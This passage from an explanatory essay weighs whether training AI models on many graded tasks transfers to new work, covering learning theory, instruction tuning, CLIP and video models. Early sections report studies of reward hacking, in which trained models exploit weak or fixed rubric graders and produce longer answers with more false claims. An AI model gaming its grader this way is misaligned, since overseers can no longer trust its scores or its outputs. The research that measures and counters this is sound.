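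Reed gives two reasons why simulations won't fill the gap. First, developers who don't understand a job can't tell whether simulated practice is making a model better at it. Second, some of the information doesn't exist yet. Nobody knows for certain whether customers will buy a new product until it goes on sale, so no simulator can contain the answer. Reed concludes that developers will have to put models to work throughout the economy and learn from the results, which will be slow and expensive.

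The argument about missing information seems the stronger of the two, because better grading can't reveal a choice nobody has made. But it applies much more to business and politics than to wiring a circuit or planning a warehouse, where a simulator can use known physics and past records. The forum proposer had also accepted part of Reed's conclusion by planning to turn failures in real use into new tasks. Toner suggests letting users mark each job an agent does as a success or a failure, but in 2025 thought too few people used agents for this to work. Far more do now. Users can only reward what looks right to them, so this grader is also open to reward hacking.

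For other work, quality is a matter of judgment. Sanderson thinks a model can tell a good student essay from a mediocre one, but not from an essay that people would want to read. It may even prefer the less insightful essay.

### Using models to grade matters of judgment

Models may still be useful judges, because recognising good work is often easier than producing it. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan et al., 2026) tested this on short stories. A small model wrote several stories, compared them in pairs and chose the best. GPT-5.2, as an outside judge, preferred the chosen story to an unselected one more than half the time, and did so more often when the small model had more stories to choose from.

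They then trained a small model with a frozen copy of itself as the judge. The model writes a group of stories, the judge compares every pair on one criterion, and each story's score is the share of comparisons it wins. Every 100 training steps, the program adds another criterion. When there are four, the newest counts for half of the score and the others for a sixth each. Changing the rubric gives the model less time to learn how to exploit any one criterion. With a fixed rubric, the training score kept rising but the stories stopped getting better within a few hundred steps. With the changing rubric, they were still improving after 1,000. Human readers preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. This is progress without human graders, but writing better stories than a small model is much easier than writing a good novel.

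In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) got a less encouraging result with fixed rubrics. They trained a model on medical and science questions and used a panel of three leading models to check the grader. With a weak grader, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the newly earned credits on medical questions early in training and 65% by the end. Often the grader had given credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part. With a stronger grader, the share rejected stayed between 15% and 21%.

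A stronger grader did not make up for a poor rubric. On medical questions, a panel of judges preferred the trained model's answers for 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers for 78.4% when it judged without one. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and less than 9% checked for errors or unwanted content. As training went on, the answers became longer and contained more false claims. The judges were all AI models and each set-up had only one training run, so the exact figures could shift.

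This also casts doubt on Motwani and colleagues' 14.6% improvement on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with doctors' rubrics. According to Mahmoud and colleagues, about three quarters of the weight in HealthBench likewise rewards answers for including things, so longer answers might explain some of the gain. The human readers' preference for the trained model's stories is harder to dismiss.

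Researchers are trying to fix flaws in rubrics. *RubricArmor* (2026) simulates a model's attempts to cheat before training begins and revises the rubric to catch them. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a model research a subject, including the ways an answer can go wrong, before it writes the criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures cheating by having a second, stronger judge grade the same answers during training. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a study in which a mixture of rubrics and checkable answers gave better results than either alone.

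A better rubric doesn't help when nobody can yet recognise good work, as happened with Galois's mathematics, or when the result depends on what customers will decide. In 2025, Toner guessed that automatic scoring would spread to some new fields but cover only a small proportion of what people want AI to do. If so, most of the rest would depend on transfer.

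## Why breadth of training should help on new tasks: the theory

Researchers have proved theorems about transfer between tasks since the 1990s. Each theorem assumes that the tasks have something in common, such as a set of useful features or a shared environment, and shows how much this helps a learner. The theorems support premise 3 only to the extent that real work has such structure.

### Sharing the cost of learning

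*A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter 2011, first published in 2000) analyses a neural network with two parts. All tasks share the lower part, which turns the raw input into a small number of features. Each task has its own small upper part, which combines those features into an answer. In handwriting recognition, for example, the shared part might learn to correct for tilted or oversized characters, which helps with every character.

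If n tasks share their features, each task needs roughly a + b/n examples. Here a is the number of examples a task would need if the features were already known, and it grows with the number of features. b grows with the number of adjustable weights in the shared part of the network. Suppose a = 100 and b = 10,000, leaving out constant factors. One task on its own needs 10,100 examples. A hundred tasks learned together need 100 + 100 = 200 each, or 20,000 in total, compared with 1,010,000 if learned separately. As more tasks are added, the number per task falls towards 100 but never below it.

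The reduction in examples per task is large only if most of the difficulty is in the shared part. If the two numbers were swapped, with a = 10,000 and b = 100, a hundred tasks would still need 10,001 examples each. Breadth makes the reduction harder to estimate, because a set of features that works for board games, wiring and accounting must be bigger than one that works for board games alone. If the wider range of tasks raised a to 1,000 and b to 1,000,000, a hundred tasks would need 11,000 examples each.

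A small experiment in *Learning Model Bias* (Baxter, 2019), a shorter paper from the 1990s, shows why training on one task isn't enough. Baxter trained networks on strings of ten 0s and 1s that contained between one and four 1s. Each task was a yes/no function that depended only on the number of 1s. A network trained on one function learned it perfectly, but its features did not separate strings with two, three and four 1s, because that function gave them all the same answer. After training on 13 functions, the features separated all four groups. The forum sceptic's chess example also relies on training on a single task, so it has the same weakness.

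The formula a + b/n is an upper bound, and *A Bayesian/Information Theoretic Model of Bias Learning* (2019) notes that an upper bound alone can't prove that joint learning needs less data. Baxter gives a nearly matching lower bound for networks with on/off features. The Bayesian analysis also finds that learning many tasks together has no advantage if the learner already knows how the tasks are distributed. A pretrained model probably falls somewhere between knowing this distribution and knowing nothing about it. If it already has many of the useful features, training on a hundred scored tasks will reduce the data it needs by less than the formula suggests.

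### Why cheaper learning is not zero-shot success

Training on a hundred tasks makes those hundred easier to learn, but Baxter's theorem requires on the order of b training tasks, or 10,000 in the example, for the features to be reliably good for a new task. This is a worst-case figure and seems far too pessimistic. In one experiment Baxter cites, features learned from 400 Japanese characters were good enough to classify some 2,600 others, even though the network that computed the features had several hundred thousand weights.

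Even with perfect features, the new task needs about a = 100 examples of its own, because the network's top part for that task starts untrained and can learn how to combine the features only from examples. So the theorem supports a definition of intelligence based on quick learning, like Chollet's, much better than it supports zero-shot transfer.

To succeed zero-shot, a network must take a description of the task along with the input. It can't have a separate part for each task, so a single set of weights has to produce the right answer for every combination of description and input. *Learning from Task Descriptions* (2020) contrasts this approach with ordinary multitask learning, which can't generalise to tasks it has no examples of. Language models already work this way, because their instructions are part of the prompt.

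The model has to learn how descriptions relate to correct behaviour, and each task counts as only one data point for learning this. A model trained on three tasks has seen three descriptions, even if it practised each task a million times.

A textbook bound shows how the number of tasks matters. Suppose developers draw N tasks at random from a large pool and score one attempt at each as a success or a failure. Suppose also that training could have produced any of M different models. Then, with probability 1 − δ, the failure rate on new tasks from the pool exceeds the failure rate on the trained tasks by at most

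√( ln(M/δ) / 2N )

If 1,000 bits can specify the model (M = 2^1000) and δ is 0.01, the gap is at most 19 percentage points for 10,000 tasks and 2 points for a million. Multiplying the number of tasks by a hundred makes this bound ten times smaller. More attempts at the same tasks don't increase N. *A Generalization Error Bound for Multi-class Domain Generalization* (2019) analyses a related set-up, in which the predictor receives the distribution of a task's inputs instead of a written description.

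For a model that takes a billion bits to specify, the textbook bound gives no useful guarantee until N, the number of training tasks, passes about 350 million. Large networks generalise much better than such bounds guarantee, so they may not need that many tasks, but a developer can't use the bound to work out how many are enough.

The description also has to be reliable. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026) derives a lower limit on zero-shot error for a simple prediction problem. If a description has reliability p, where 1 means it always fits the task, the zero-shot error is at least 1 − p times the error without a description, however detailed the description is. At p = 0.9, at least a tenth of that error remains, and only examples can remove it.

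Experiments broadly agree with the theory. On two test problems in *Using Task Descriptions in Lifelong Machine Learning for Improved Performance* (2017), one involving a robot arm, zero-shot results improved as the number of training tasks increased. The researchers said they could not guarantee the improvement.

### Diversity matters more than the count

A gym could contain a hundred thousand tasks that all exercise the same few abilities. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, give a condition that rules this out. They also use a network with shared features and a separate top part for each task. Their training tasks are (ν, ε)-diverse if, for every set of features h′ that the network might learn,

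d(h′; h) ≤ d̄(h′; h) / ν + ε

- h is the true set of features, the one that actually determines the right answers.
- d̄(h′; h) is the average extra error on the training tasks from using h′ in place of h, after refitting each task's own part as well as possible.
- d(h′; h) is the same extra error on the worst of the new tasks.
- ν measures diversity, and ε is a small allowance.

Features that do well on the training tasks can't do much worse on any new task unless ν is small. If the extra error in training is 0.01 and ε is 0, the extra error on the worst new task is at most 0.02 when ν is 0.5. When ν is 0.01, the limit rises to 1, which may offer no protection.

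Suppose the right answers in some line of work depend on cost, speed and safety, but every training task involves only cost and speed. The network can ignore safety without making any extra mistakes in training, and it will fail on a new task in which safety matters. Adding another thousand tasks about cost and speed won't help. When each task is a weighted sum of features, the condition requires the training tasks' weights, taken together, to cover every direction in the space of features.

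The condition leads to a bound on the avoidable error on a new task. With n training tasks, s examples of each and m examples of the new task, and leaving out constants, logarithms and ε, the bound is

(1/ν) × √( (a + b/n) / s ) + √( a/m )

Here a and b stand for the complexity of the task-specific and shared parts, much as they do in Baxter's formula. With a = 100, b = 10,000, n = 100, s = 20,000 and m = 10,000, each square root is 0.1, so the bound is 0.2 if ν is 1 but 1.1 if ν is 0.1. When m is zero the second term is infinite, so this theorem doesn't cover zero-shot transfer either. The theorem also assumes examples with correct answers, whereas RL provides only scores for the model's own attempts, so its example counts can't be read as numbers of rollouts.

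### A threshold in small transformers

A network trained on many tasks might also memorise them. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, tested when this happens in small transformers, the type of network behind language models. Each task was defined by eight hidden numbers. Each example in the prompt gave eight random inputs and an output, calculated by multiplying each input by its hidden number, adding the results, and then adding some noise. The transformer had to predict the output for the next set of inputs.

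One way to do this is to compare the examples with every task from training and favour the tasks that fit. This gives the lowest possible error on the trained tasks but does badly on new ones. The other way is to estimate the hidden numbers with ridge regression, a standard statistical method that works for any task of this form.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved as if it were using the memorised list. With more tasks, it gradually got better at new ones. The effect of training longer on the same tasks reversed at a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below the threshold, longer training moved the transformer towards the memorised list and made it worse at new tasks. Above the threshold, longer training moved it towards the general method, even though the memorised list would still have given a lower training error.

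Doubling the length of the hidden list roughly doubled the threshold, while the number of possible lists grew exponentially. A smaller transformer had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, so extra capacity can raise the number of tasks needed to discourage memorising, although widening the larger model made no difference.

This is the best evidence here that breadth can change what a network learns, not just how efficiently it learns. But every new task was another list of eight numbers from the same bell-curve distribution, and the prompt included examples of it, so this was few-shot learning on tasks very similar to the trained ones. *Transformers as Algorithms* (2023) likewise found better transfer when the new task was closer to the trained ones. The threshold also can't be used as a target for a real gym because, as Raventós and colleagues acknowledge, it is unclear how to divide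 real text into tasks and measure their diversity.

### New combinations of old skills

Real tasks usually require several skills at once. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, give the example of a sentence in which councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence". To work out who "they" are, a reader needs grammar, a grasp of cause and effect, and some knowledge of councils and demonstrations.

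With 1,000 skills there are 499,500 possible pairs and about 41 billion sets of four. No developer could build a task for each set. A billion training passages that each used four skills would cover at most 2.4% of the sets of four, so a model that could handle even 10% must have learned to combine skills in ways absent from those passages. The largest text collections contain more than a billion passages, but there are probably more than 1,000 skills too. With 10,000 skills there are about 416 trillion sets of four, far too many for a model to have memorised.

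The count shows that success on many combinations can't come from memory, but not that a model will succeed. To argue that it will, Arora and Goyal rely on scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction error falls as the model and its training data grow. Under the law they use, making both ten times larger roughly halves the avoidable part of the error.

If we join passages in pairs and count a pair as a failure when the model gets either half wrong, the failure rate for pairs is at most double the rate for single passages. A model with half the error therefore does at least as well on pairs as the old model did on single passages. Each pair also uses twice as many skills, which can be grouped two by two. From this, Arora and Goyal prove that a tenfold increase in scale raises the guaranteed competence on pairs of skills to the level previously guaranteed for single skills. Another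 tenfold increase does the same for sets of four.

If many unfamiliar jobs are new mixtures of familiar skills, this could help a model do many of them. But the proof assumes that passages mix skills at random. A gym where chess tasks use only chess skills and wiring tasks use only wiring skills would violate that assumption, which is a reason to build tasks that combine skills from different fields. The proof also covers only text of the same kind as the training text, and it doesn't show how a model could acquire a skill that was missing from training.

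### What a competent agent must contain

Richens and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, reason in the opposite direction. They start with an agent that is good at a wide variety of multi-step goals in an environment, and prove that it must have learned to predict how that environment behaves. An agent counts as good if its chance of reaching a goal is never too far below the best possible. The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and that the odds of each next state depend only on the current state and the agent's action.

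The proof extracts the predictions from the agent's choices. Suppose a door opens on 70% of pushes. Someone offers the agent a choice of two goals for the next 100 pushes: the door opens at most r times, or more than r times. A competent agent chooses "more than" when r is 50 and "at most" when r is 90, and it switches at around 70. An observer can therefore infer the 70% from the agent's choices alone, so the agent must contain that information. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) gives the error of such estimates as proportional to 1/√n, where n is the depth of the goals, roughly the number of planning steps they require. It also extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and to less general agents.

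This makes transfer between goals more plausible. An agent that can predict how the online shop's software responds to changes has most of what it needs to handle a request nobody has made before. But the theorem assumes the agent is competent, so it doesn't show that training on many tasks will produce such an agent. It shows that an observer could extract the agent's predictions, but not that the agent can use them for goals outside the range it was good at.

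*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use "world model" for many different things, including learned simulators and video generators. In this theorem, the term means only the transition probabilities of one environment. An agent that has mastered chess must contain the rules of chess, but not necessarily those of any other environment.

*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) bases its argument on this difference. It argues that adding tasks within one environment mainly improves performance under that environment's rules, and that to prepare an agent for new rules, developers have to vary the rules themselves, including the available actions, their effects and the feedback. It is a position paper, separate from the experiments that vary the number of environments.

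### Where the guarantees stop

Every result above has to assume some shared structure because of the "no free lunch" theorem, which Goldfeder and colleagues used to argue against general intelligence. Four yes/no questions have 16 possible patterns of answers. If all 16 are equally likely, learning three of the answers leaves two patterns, one with a yes for the fourth question and one with a no, so any method of guessing the fourth is right half the time on average. In the same way, if every pairing of task descriptions with correct behaviour were equally likely, training on 100 tasks would reveal nothing about task 101. Baxter similarly notes that a learner gains nothing for new tasks from old ones if it treats every possible function as a candidate and can't narrow the range.

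Real tasks of many kinds involve the same arithmetic, physics and language, so the theorem doesn't count against premise 3. It only means that a proof of transfer must start with an assumption about what tasks have in common.

Baxter assumes that new tasks come from the same distribution as the trained ones, meaning the same pool with the same frequencies. The textbook bound requires this too. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the average error across new tasks. If the expected error on a new task is 0.05, up to one task in ten could still have an error of 0.5 or more.

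A low average failure rate guarantees even less about performance in any one field. If legal tasks make up 1% of the pool, a model that fails 2% of all tasks could be failing every legal task. If the pool contains no legal tasks, the average puts no limit on how badly the model does at law.

The proposal breaks the same-distribution assumption by design, because it relies on transfer for tasks that no program can score, and those tasks are not a random sample from the gym's pool. If developers held back a random tenth of the gym's tasks and tested the model on them, the theorems would apply, but the test would mostly measure near transfer.

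The diversity condition of Tripuraneni and colleagues covers even the worst new task and doesn't require new tasks to come from the same pool. However, their theorem assumes that all tasks have the same distribution of inputs, which isn't true of chess positions and exam questions about contracts. The condition is also defined in terms of the true features, which nobody knows for real work, so a developer can't check it before training. None of these guarantees therefore covers far transfer, such as from games to a law exam.

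The lack of a guarantee is not evidence that far transfer fails. The bounds were much too pessimistic for Japanese characters, and they may be here too. They also apply to learners that know nothing before training, whereas a pretrained model has been trained on a lot of text about law. The exam may be unlike every scored task but similar to something the model learned from text. Training on the scored tasks would then only have to make the model better at using that knowledge, which requires much less transfer than learning law from chess.

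## Zero-shot results from text, images and video

Pretraining uses no grader or reward, but it exposes a model to far more kinds of task than any set of graded exercises, so it is a natural place to look for transfer. This breadth also makes transfer hard to prove, because almost any test task might be somewhere in the data.

### Text prediction as practice at many tasks

Some web pages give an English sentence followed by its French translation, and a model that predicts the French words well has to do some translating. To predict the text of other pages, it has to answer a quiz question or summarize an article. Predicting text therefore amounts to training on many unlabelled tasks at once. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes this effect in GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights trained on 8 million web pages. The text contained what OpenAI calls "naturally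 occurring demonstrations of many tasks".

GPT-2 could answer questions, summarise and translate to some extent without training aimed at those tasks, though specialised systems did all three better. It set a record of 70.7% on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. People score over 92%. OpenAI found that about half of GPT-2's writing samples were reasonable on subjects the web covers heavily, such as Brexit, but that it could do badly on technical or obscure ones.

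GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested it with an instruction alone, with one worked example, and with as many examples as would fit in the prompt, usually 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the instruction alone was enough for most of the score. GPT-3 got 64.3% right with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. But on a hard test of judging whether one sentence follows from another, it did little better than guessing, even with examples. Both models have since been replaced, and their successors also go through the RL stage that laboratories added in 2025.

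Brown and colleagues couldn't say whether GPT-3 learned tasks from the prompt or recognised tasks it had already seen in training, and thought the answer varied by task. The ability to translate must come from pretraining, since no prompt could teach French. Using an invented word looks more like new learning. When they defined "to screeg" as to swing a sword at something, GPT-3 wrote a sentence in which two people "screeghed at each other". But the task was familiar even though the word was new, because dictionaries are full of definitions followed by example sentences. The prompt also contained worked examples with other invented words.

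Brown and colleagues had tried to remove benchmark questions from the training text, but a bug left some in and retraining would have cost too much. Instead, they flagged every test question that shared a run of about 13 words with the training text, and compared GPT-3's score on the unflagged questions with its score on all of them. They flagged more than half of the questions in a quarter of the benchmarks, yet most scores hardly changed. However, the training text contained 132 Winograd schemas. It also contained almost all of several other benchmarks, which they left out of their results.

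This kind of check finds copied questions, but it can't show that the model wasn't trained on the task. If a model were trained on a million translated sentences, translation would be a trained task even if none of those sentences were in the test.

### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning is a short second round of training on tasks that come with written instructions and correct answers. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) tested whether it improves performance on whole types of task left out of the tuning. They sorted 62 datasets into 12 types, such as translation, reading comprehension and inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another). To test a type, they tuned a copy of a 137-billion-weight model only on the other types. They also left out closely related types, so a copy tested on inference had not been tuned on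 recognising paraphrases either.

The tuned model, called FLAN, beat GPT-3's zero-shot scores on 20 of 25 datasets, although GPT-3 was larger. Several follow-up experiments bear directly on premise 3:

- **More types of task:** They held out three types and added seven others one at a time. The average score on the held-out types rose with every addition except sentiment analysis, and was still rising at seven.
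- **More datasets of each type:** Using up to four instead of one improved results by almost 10% on average. Rewording each instruction in up to ten ways made little difference.
- **No instructions:** On four held-out types, FLAN averaged 55.2. The average fell to about 47 when the tuning data gave only the name of each task and dataset, and to 37.3 when it gave neither.
- **Smaller models:** In models with 8 billion weights or fewer, tuning made results on the held-out types worse. Wei and colleagues suggest that the training tasks may have used up the small models' capacity, which would make premise 2 partly a question of size.

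However, scores on held-out tasks can rise without much new skill. For the translation test, FLAN's tuning included no translation, yet its zero-shot score from French to English rose from 7.2 to 35.5 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of how closely the output matches human translations. The untuned model could already translate, scoring 34.7 when its prompt included five worked examples, so tuning mostly taught it to translate on request.

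Results on inference tasks are more mixed. On one hard dataset, where guessing gets 33.3%, the untuned model scored 39.6% without examples and 39.0% with five, while FLAN scored 47.7% without any. Examples did not improve the untuned model's score, so tuning may have added an ability that the untuned model lacked. On another inference dataset, FLAN scored 43.0%, below the 54.7% that the untuned model reached with examples.

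Wei and colleagues also checked whether the tests shared runs of words with the pretraining text. The hard inference dataset overlapped almost completely, but nearly always in the background passages, which came from Wikipedia, rather than in the statements the model had to judge. They found no sign that overlap generally raised scores. However, they separated task types only during tuning. The pretraining collection held 2.49 trillion tokens, about a tenth of them not in English, and nobody had removed translation or any other type of task from it.

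Later projects used many more tasks. T0 (2021) also held out whole task types, and with 11 billion weights it matched or beat GPT-3 on most held-out datasets. The size at which tuning starts to help is therefore not fixed. Super-NaturalInstructions (2022) collected 1,616 tasks. Scores on held-out types kept rising with the number of training tasks, but using more than about 64 examples per task hardly helped. This fits the theory, in which breadth matters more for new tasks than extra practice at old ones.

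The gains from adding tasks flattened in Flan-PaLM (2022), a 540-billion-weight model tuned on 1,836 tasks. Most of the improvement came from the first 282. The Flan-PaLM paper offers two explanations. One is that the extra tasks may not have been different enough from the earlier ones, in which case a more varied gym could do better. The other is that tuning may mainly help a model express what it learned in pretraining, which would limit what any gym of this kind could add.

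FLAN's translation scores and its small amount of tuning both favour the second explanation. The tuning ran for 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens each, or about 246 million tokens. That is a ten-thousandth of the pretraining collection, which seems very little for learning a dozen kinds of task from scratch. RL runs can be far longer, so this limit may not apply to them.

### How CLIP names what is in a picture

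With images, it is easier to see what a model has and hasn't practised. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, presented CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned from 400 million images and their captions. Each training step works like this:

1. One network turns each image in a batch into a list of numbers, and a second network turns each caption into a list of the same length.
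2. The program measures how similar every image's list is to every caption's. A batch has 32,768 pairs, so this gives over a billion similarities.
3. For each image, the program converts the similarities into probabilities. Caption *i*, with similarity sᵢ, gets the probability exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(sⱼ/τ), where τ is a number that sets how sharply the model favours the best match.
4. The program calculates a penalty from the true caption's probability, as in text prediction. It does the same for each caption across all the images, then adjusts both networks to lower the penalties.

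To classify a photo, CLIP needs only the names of the categories. A user turns each name into a caption, such as "a photo of a tench" or "a photo of a goldfish", and CLIP chooses the caption most similar to the photo. If the similarity is 0.30 for the tench and 0.27 for the goldfish, and τ is 0.01, the tench gets a probability of about 95%. The wording of the caption matters because a bare name can be ambiguous. "Boxer", for example, may mean a dog or an athlete. Improving the wording and averaging over 80 versions of the caption raised accuracy by almost 5 percentage points on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories of photo.

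CLIP classified 76.2% of ImageNet images correctly without training on any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled photos. The best earlier zero-shot result was 11.5%. CLIP matched the accuracy of ResNet-50, a well-known network that had trained on those photos.

CLIP's zero-shot result on ImageNet is near transfer at best. CLIP was not trained on ImageNet itself, but it had probably been trained on captioned pictures of most of the things in the test. To collect training data, Radford and colleagues searched for captions containing any of 500,000 terms, including every entry in WordNet, the dictionary-like database from which ImageNet takes its categories. They kept up to 20,000 image-caption pairs per term, whereas ImageNet has about 1,280 labelled photos per category. The training task of matching pictures to captions is also close to the test task of choosing a category name.

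Radford and colleagues used a duplicate detector to check whether test images also appeared in the training data. In the typical dataset, about 2% of the test images had a near-copy in training, and the largest effect they found on any dataset's score was 0.6 percentage points. Copying doesn't explain the result, but the check didn't measure how often each category appeared in training. They also admit that they kept consulting test results while developing CLIP.

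CLIP did much worse when its training data lacked relevant examples. It was close to guessing when judging the distance to the nearest car. It read only 88% of handwritten digits correctly, less than a very simple classifier that works directly on the pixels. Radford and colleagues searched the training images and found almost none that looked like those digits. They conclude that CLIP does little to fix the poor generalization of neural networks and instead avoids the problem by training on so much data that few things are new to it, which supports broad training coverage.

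A test on 37 breeds of cats and dogs compared CLIP with people. Given only the breed names, people got 54% right and CLIP got 93.5%. After seeing one example picture of each breed, people got 76% right. CLIP couldn't use examples nearly as well. When Radford and colleagues trained a simple classifier on CLIP's features, it needed about four labelled pictures per category, averaged over many datasets, to match CLIP's accuracy with names alone. CLIP had more knowledge, but people learned faster, and Chollet's definition of intelligence is based on how fast a system learns.

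### Linear gains from exponential data

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, measured how much zero-shot results depend on the training data. They took 4,029 concepts, mostly objects, from 27 tests and counted how often each appeared in five collections of captioned images. A captioned image counted only if the caption mentioned the concept and an image-tagging model found it in the picture. They compared these counts with the performance of 34 models, including ten versions of CLIP.

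Accuracy on a concept rose roughly in a straight line as the number of examples grew exponentially:

accuracy ≈ α + β × log₁₀(number of examples)

Suppose α is 20 and β is 10, so every tenfold increase in examples adds 10 percentage points. A concept with 100 examples then gets 40%, one with 1,000 gets 50% and one with 10,000 gets 60%. Going from 40% to 50% takes 900 more examples, but going from 60% to 70% takes 90,000 more.

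The pattern held in two checks. Udandarao and colleagues took a collection of 200 million training images and removed the 50 million most similar to the tests. Accuracy was substantially lower, but it still rose with the logarithm of the count. It also rose this way in models trained entirely on artificial images and captions.

If knowledge of other concepts carried over fully, the number of examples of the concept itself would hardly matter. It matters a great deal, so transfer between concepts must be limited. This seriously weakens CLIP as evidence for premise 3. However, the same curve should not be applied to every skill. Names are arbitrary, and nobody can tell what an ocarina looks like from the word alone, whereas a method for tracing faults in software may work on a program the model has never seen. The comparison is also between different concepts, and rare ones may be harder to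 recognize however many pictures a model trains on, as with a wormsnake, which is easily confused with other small snakes.

On this curve, each equal gain in accuracy multiplies the data required and the computing needed to process it. Collecting more of the web is a particularly wasteful way to improve on rare things. More than two thirds of the concepts were very rare, and much the same ones were rare in every collection. A developer who wants ten times as many wormsnakes from the web also has to process ten times as many dogs. In a purpose-built gym, developers can add the rare item alone, which is an advantage of the forum proposal. But if graded tasks follow the same curve, each tenfold increase in data would still add only a fixed number of points of accuracy.

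Larger models seem to get more out of rare examples. Udandarao and colleagues built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts and gave it to 40 models. All of them scored lower on it than on ImageNet, by up to 20 percentage points. But among the larger models, each extra point on ImageNet went with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts, so the gap narrowed as ImageNet scores rose.

### Video generators

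Video models carry the same idea into moving pictures. Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, tested Veo 3, a video generator made by Google, their own employer. The user supplies an image and an instruction, and Veo generates an eight-second video that starts from that image. A maze becomes a task for Veo if the instruction is to show a mouse finding its way to the cheese. They tried 62 tasks, 12 times each, and judged the videos themselves. The results ranged widely:

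| Task | Successes in 12 attempts |
| --- | --- |
| Sharpen a blurred photo | 12 |
| Show two robot hands opening a jar | 12 |
| Turn a photo into an outline drawing | 11 |
| Pack the objects that fit into a backpack | 9 |
| Drive a robot to a marked area | 7 |
| Guide a mouse through a maze | 2 |
| Pop numbered bubbles in order | 1 |
| Colour a black-and-white photo | 1 |
| Work out the rule of a grid puzzle and apply it | 1 |

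Wiedemer and colleagues treat any success as a sign that the model has the ability, and a high success rate as a sign that it is reliable. The first standard is generous for tasks where the model succeeded once in 12 attempts. They also measured seven tasks more carefully, often counting the best of ten attempts. On small mazes, Veo 3 found a legal route within ten attempts 78% of the time, compared with 14% for Veo 2, released months earlier. A model with a 14% chance of solving a maze on each attempt would also reach 78% in ten. In another test, Veo had to line up between one and nine animals without losing or adding any, and it got the number right within ten attempts up to 93% of the time. Ten random guesses would include the right number about 69% of the time.

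Some of Veo 3's failures were systematic. In visual analogies, it could often copy a change of colour or size, but did worse than chance when the change was a reflection or a rotation. It also failed to show how to fold laundry or move a sofa through a small door. The wording of the instructions also made a large difference. When Veo 3 had to complete a symmetrical pattern, it scored 40 percentage points higher with the best wording than with the worst on recognisable shapes, and 64 points higher on random patterns.

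It is much less clear than with FLAN that these tasks were untrained. The web has plenty of animated mazes and cooking demonstrations, and a model that learns to continue such videos is practising the tasks they show, much as GPT-2 practised translation. Wiedemer and colleagues argue that Veo learned only to generate video, and that of the classic image-processing tasks they tried, only removing noise is part of that training. This describes the training objective rather than the contents of the videos. One result hints that the contents matter, as Veo was better at separating objects from their background when the instruction asked for a green background instead of a white one, possibly because green screens are common in video.

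Wiedemer and colleagues did check whether a language model was solving the tasks for Veo, because Google's software uses one to rewrite each instruction. They think this model probably solved the small Sudoku puzzles that Veo appeared to complete. For mazes, robot navigation and symmetry, they confirmed that a leading language model could not reliably find the answer from the image alone.

Benchmarks from 2026 test video models more strictly. *VGI-Bench* (2026) uses realistic, goal-directed tasks and includes controls for whether a task is feasible. *VR-JEPA* (2026) reports tests on 100 visual reasoning tasks, 50 from families in the benchmark's training set and 50 from other families. This split would let researchers calculate a transfer ratio. Scoring is a weak point because AI models have become the standard judges of generated images, according to a survey of earlier work in *ViGoR-Bench*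 (2026). The split also accounts only for the benchmark's own training set. One model in the *VR-JEPA* comparison is an existing video generator with extra training on such tasks, and its original training videos could have included any of the 50 held-out tasks.

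## Agents and robots trained on many games, worlds and tasks

Nobody can be sure which tasks a text or video model's training data contained. Researchers who train an agent from scratch in simulated games avoid this problem because they choose every game it plays and can keep some back for testing. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a large experiment of this kind in 2021, two years before the forum exchange about game 101.

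### How many levels it takes to learn one game

An agent can do well at a game by memorising it. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen to measure how often this happens. Procgen is a set of 16 simple video games in which a program generates as many levels as needed. The researchers trained agents on 100 to 100,000 levels of a game and tested them on new ones. In almost every game, agents trained on few levels did far better on those levels than on new ones, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels.

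In another experiment, agents played the levels of each game in the same order on every attempt, always starting from the first, much as in the Atari games that researchers had relied on until then. The agents became competent at the first several levels of most games. When Cobbe and colleagues tested them on randomly drawn levels instead, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

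Each of these agents played only one game, so success on a new level of that game was not transfer to a new task. The result still gives a sense of scale for premise 3. If an agent needs thousands of levels to cope with new levels of one simple game, 100 games look like a small sample for learning about games in general.

### Gato and the cost of sharing weights

Gato, a DeepMind model with 1.2 billion weights, could play Atari games, caption photos, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) converted text, images, button presses and joint movements into tokens so that one network could learn 604 tasks the way a language model learns text. For the games and control tasks, Gato imitated recordings of specialist agents, most of them trained by RL on a single task, but Gato itself had no RL training.

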